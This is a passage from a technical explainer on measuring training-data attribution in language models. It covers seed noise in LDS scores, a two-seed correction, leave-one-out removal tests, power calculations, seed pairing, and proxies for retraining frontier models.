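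| Dataset | λ | Perfect method, one seed | Perfect method, five seeds | Perfect method, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.24 with one seed per subset and 0.385 with five. Methods tested on the same models lose about the same proportion of their scores, so their ranking should stay the same. Comparisons between papers are less reliable because the number of seeds can differ. A method with a true correlation of 0.35 would score 0.27 with five seeds and appear to beat the method with a true correlation of 0.5 if that was tested with one.

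The image classifier started from random weights, while both language models started from pretrained ones. That may be why λ is so much lower for the language models, although the tasks and architectures also differ.

The ratio λ also depends on how much data the test removes. If each example has its own small effect and the effects add up, the variance between subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data kept. Keeping 99 percent instead of half makes that variance about 25 times smaller, which raises a λ of 3.43 to about 87. With five seeds, a perfect method would score only 0.23. MAGIC's score of 0.96 with 1 percent of the data removed came from retraining with the original randomness, so it isn't comparable with scores from fresh seeds.

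The lower score of 0.24 understates how well a method predicts the average over many assistants, where the true correlation is 0.5. But if the shop will train one assistant and wants to know how well the method predicts that one, 0.24 is the correct figure.

### Correcting the score with two seeds

Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise but leaves fewer subsets for the same number of models. Vary and colleagues instead measure the noise and subtract it. They train R models on each subset, with R at least two, and compute the variance between models that share a subset. Dividing this variance by R gives the noise that remains in each subset's average. Subtracting that from the variance of the averages across subsets estimates the signal.

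Suppose the shop trains two assistants on each of 200 random halves. The variance between assistants trained on the same half is 32 (in squared percentage points), and the variance of the 200 averages is 25. Noise accounts for 32/2 = 16 of the 25, so the signal variance is 9. If the method's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the averages, the corrected correlation is

0.3 × √(25/9) = 0.5.

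On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20. It also reproduced the usual five-seed score as accurately as five-seed averaging did, with two to five times fewer models. The reference score in the 20-seed comparison was itself a corrected estimate from other seeds, so that comparison shows only that a few seeds give nearly the same answer as many. The argument that this answer is correct depends on the derivation.

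The derivation assumes that the subsets are independent random draws, that every model has its own seed, and that these seeds are independent of any randomness in the attribution method. The WikiText-2 experiment departs from this by using the same set of seeds for every subset. If a seed raises all the results equally, the correlation doesn't change, and Vary and colleagues remove this shift before estimating the noise, but some dependence between subsets may remain.

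The formula applies to ordinary correlation, but LDS uses rank correlation. Converting between the two assumes that predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution. The data from QNLI and WikiText-2 depart from this distribution, but the conversion's average error stayed below 0.006 in all 220 settings compared.

The correction becomes unstable when noise dominates, because a small error in the noise estimate can then make the estimated signal variance close to zero or negative. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the estimated signal variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance. The correction can therefore at most double a correlation, and it restores only part of the lost correlation when λ/R is above 3.

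Two smaller errors are worth fixing at the same time. A rank correlation from a handful of subsets tends to be too close to zero. With eight subsets and a true value of 0.48, it is about 0.05 too low on average. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that uses Kendall's τ, the share of pairs the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order:

corrected rank correlation = [(M + 1) × rank correlation − 3τ] / (M − 2)

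where M is the number of subsets. With this formula, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it. The other error is in the predictions, which vary with the trained model that the method analyses. Averaging predictions over several models raises the score, so a report should give the number of models on both sides of the comparison.

The correction can also show that noise accounts for little of a low score. On WikiText-2, the influence method EK-FAC had a five-seed LDS of 0.464. With λ at 0.39, removing the noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the gap between EK-FAC's score and a perfect one comes from the method's own error.

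### Removing one example at a time

A good linear datamodeling score (LDS) supports claims about large random changes to the training data. Each prediction is a sum over half the training set, so errors about individual examples can cancel. A good LDS is therefore weaker evidence about the customer's complaint, which concerns a single case, E.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, directly tested the effect of removing single training passages. LoRIF is an influence method that compresses the stored gradients of training examples, which makes it practical to search millions of examples. For the test, they used GPT-2 small, 1,024 training passages and 487 test passages. They chose 50 training passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550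 runs.

They paired the seeds, so all 51 models with the same seed started with the same weights and saw the data in the same order. They deleted each passage from its own batch of eight and left the other seven in place so later batches didn't shift. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used deterministic hardware settings. They measured the effect of each removal as the change in a test passage's loss, averaged over the 50 seeds.

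The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across the 50 removals, computed for each test passage and then averaged, was 0.3966 for LoRIF and 0.3648 for LoGRA, an earlier method that shrinks the gradients by random projection but doesn't compress them further. If the effects follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that LoRIF correctly picks the more influential of two random passages about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough to help make a shortlist, but it is weak evidence for attributing an output to any one passage.

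The scores may understate both methods, because averaging over 50 seeds leaves some noise in the measured effects. Li and colleagues don't report how much, so we can't correct for it. They also calculated the predictions from the same 50 full-data models they used to measure the effects, so the test doesn't show how well the methods predict results for new seeds. The 95 percent interval for LoRIF, from 0.385 to 0.408, reflects only the choice of test passages, so another 50 removals or another 50 seeds could give a result outside it.

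Removing groups of passages gave clearer results. Li and colleagues ranked all 232,585 training passages for each of ten test passages, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained with three paired seeds. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Removing the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity by 0.87, while removing the 128 it ranked lowest reduced perplexity by 0.07. Both removals shorten training by the same amount, so the difference comes from which passages were missing. The ranking is therefore informative about groups, though unreliable for pairs of individual passages.

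### How many models a removal test needs

An investigator can calculate the number of models with the same formula as for resampled outputs, using the variance between seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between models trained on the same data and δ is the effect to detect, then for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level

models per condition = 7.85 × 2σ²/δ².

If removing E changes the probability of refusal by a tenth of σ, this gives 7.85 × 2/0.01 = 1,570 models with E and another 1,570 without it. For the shop's assistants, σ is 4 percentage points, so a tenth of σ is 0.4 points.

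Pairing the seeds can reduce the number. If two runs with the same seed, one with E and one without, have results with a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r), and

pairs = 7.85 × 2σ²(1 − r)/δ².

| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed for an effect of σ/10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 785 |
| 0.9 | 157 |
| 0.99 | 16 |

Both formulas require an estimate of σ, and a few runs don't give a good one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training recipe, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

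The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 percent power would take about 11 seeds per condition. But three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation (σ) from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The same calculation gives 3 seeds per condition for the lowest σ and about 400 for the highest. With 20 pilot runs, the upper limit for σ would be less than twice the lower limit.

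*Signal and Noise* (2025) compares several sources of variation in language model training, including starting weights and data order. It recommends estimating variation from the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run, which requires no extra training. This is a reasonable first guess, but all the checkpoints come from one seed, so the estimate misses differences that would appear only with another seed.

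The noise also depends on what is measured. In the three Greek runs, the typical length of the reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words, while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. So the shop would need to estimate σ for refusals specifically.

The standard check compares averages, so it will miss a training example that makes retrained assistants less consistent without changing their average, as in the cases that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found. Detecting a change in spread also takes many models. If the results follow a bell curve, detecting a 20 percent increase in the standard deviation takes about 7.85/(ln 1.2)² = 236 models per condition.

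### When pairing seeds fails

Pairing helps only if two runs stay similar after one of them loses an example. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) found that they may not. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with identical settings, except that in the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points. Both ended near 90 percent, but when they repeated the experiment with different weights, the final accuracies varied about as much as with new seeds. A small language model behaved the same way.

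Their result implies a value for r, although they don't report one. The correlation between two runs that share a seed and differ only in some tiny detail is

r = 1 − (variance within a seed)/(total variance).

If the two variances are about equal, r is close to zero. Even if the standard deviation within a seed were 95 percent of the total, r would be about 0.1, and pairing would save only a tenth of the runs. Removing an example changes training more than changing the last digit of one weight does, so if the shop's assistants behaved like these models, pairing would probably help little.

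Hardware noise can also make retrained models differ. Summers and Dinneen found that rounding differences in the software library they used produced as much variation as new starting weights. Using the same seeds across training runs may therefore achieve nothing if the hardware isn't deterministic.

Pretrained models are more promising. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with identical randomness after slightly changing the weights of one. When training started from random weights, changing a single weight early on reliably led the two networks to different solutions. Pretrained networks tolerated changes that were orders of magnitude larger, but the tolerance varied greatly between tasks, and in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable. The researchers measured divergence mainly by how much the loss rises along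 a straight line between the two sets of weights. Models can diverge by that measure and still refuse equally often, so the finding doesn't directly give a value of r.

It may also matter when the removed example would first appear in training, because paired runs are identical until that batch. Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity falls rapidly as training proceeds. Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness started after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when it started at the beginning. The two studies measure different things, and neither is a good basis for assuming that examples first seen late in training are easy to test.

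Sharing only the starting weights may be enough. In the removal tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the average p-value for handwritten digits fell from 0.33 to 0.025 when all models started from the same weights and only the data order varied. For colour photographs it fell only from 0.69 to 0.49. An effect measured this way may differ for other starting weights. This is not a problem for a company that fine-tunes one pretrained model, since all its assistants start from the same weights.

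The correlation of 0.9 is therefore an assumption, which the shop could check in a pilot. It could train 20 pairs of assistants, with one of each pair trained without E, and compute r for the refusal probability. If r were 0.9 in the pilot, its 95 percent interval would be about 0.76 to 0.96, so the full test would need between 60 and 380 pairs.

### More outputs cannot replace more models

These calculations assume that the investigator knows each model's refusal probability exactly. An investigator who has to estimate it by drawing outputs adds sampling noise to the training noise. With K outputs per model and an average refusal rate of p, the variance of one model's measured rate is approximately

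σ² + p(1 − p)/K.

More outputs reduce only the second term. For the shop, p is 0.30 and σ is 0.04, so the terms are 0.0016 and 0.21/K. They are equal at about 131 outputs. The table gives the number of models needed to detect a change of 2 percentage points without pairing.

| Outputs per model | Models per condition |
|---|---|
| 10 | 887 |
| 100 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 71 |
| Unlimited | 63 |

Suppose the shop trains one assistant with E and one without it, then draws a million answers from each. The standard error of the difference in refusal rates is less than 0.1 points, but two assistants trained on the same data typically differ by 5 or 6 points. The shop will almost certainly find a highly significant difference even if E has no effect, so it will learn almost nothing about E from this comparison.

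The best number of outputs depends on what they cost. For a given precision, the total cost is lowest when

K = √[(cost of training a model / cost of an output) × p(1 − p)/σ²].

If training an assistant costs as much as 10,000 answers, this gives about 1,150 answers per assistant.

When pairing works, the number of answers drawn per assistant matters more, because pairing reduces the training noise but not the sampling noise. With r at 0.9, detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take 157 pairs without sampling noise, but it takes 363 if the shop draws 1,000 answers per assistant and 178 if it draws 10,000. Reading the refusal probability from a single token avoids the need for these extra pairs.

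For the LDS, sampling noise increases λ. Sampling noise and training noise both add to the variance between models trained on the same subset, so the two-seed correction removes both, as long as the investigator draws separate outputs from each model.

### What can stand in for retraining a frontier model

Training a frontier model 1,570 times to test one document is impractical. An investigator can run a smaller test, but has to state what it leaves unproved.

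Removing a group of similar examples produces a larger effect. If ten cases like E each change the refusal probability by a tenth of σ and their effects add up, removing all ten changes it by a full σ, and 16 models per condition are enough to detect the change. But the result doesn't show that E contributed anything. The other nine may have caused the whole change, or any five of the ten might have been enough to produce the full effect, in which case removing E alone would change nothing.

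Repeating only the fine-tuning takes far less computation than repeating the pretraining, and every run can start from the same weights. Li and colleagues also tested fine-tuning data in their large models, which have 7 and 70 billion parameters, and left pretraining scale to future work. Removing a document from the fine-tuning data may have no effect because the model already learned the same thing from a copy in the pretraining data. Any effect that does appear holds for that pretrained model and could be different for another.

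A smaller model trained on the same data can be retrained many more times, but it may not show the behaviour, or may learn it from different examples. Li and colleagues retrained only one model, with 124 million parameters, and the largest model whose outputs they attributed has over 500 times as many. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the effect grows, shrinks or reverses as models get larger, but applying that trend to the frontier model would still be an extrapolation.

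For their large models, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score, which needs no retraining. They took the examples a method ranked highest for a given text, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much more likely the text became. Across the gradient-based methods they tried on GPT-2 small, this score correlated with the LDS. But it measures the effect of training on an example again at the end, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it. If the model already gives a fact high probability, another repetition might barely raise it, even if the model learned the fact from that example.

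Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Checking whether it succeeded requires retrained models, and the result can depend on the original training seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) applied several unlearning methods to copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with five different seeds. With some methods, the results covered nearly the whole range from failure to success. The developer of a frontier model usually has a model from only one seed to test.
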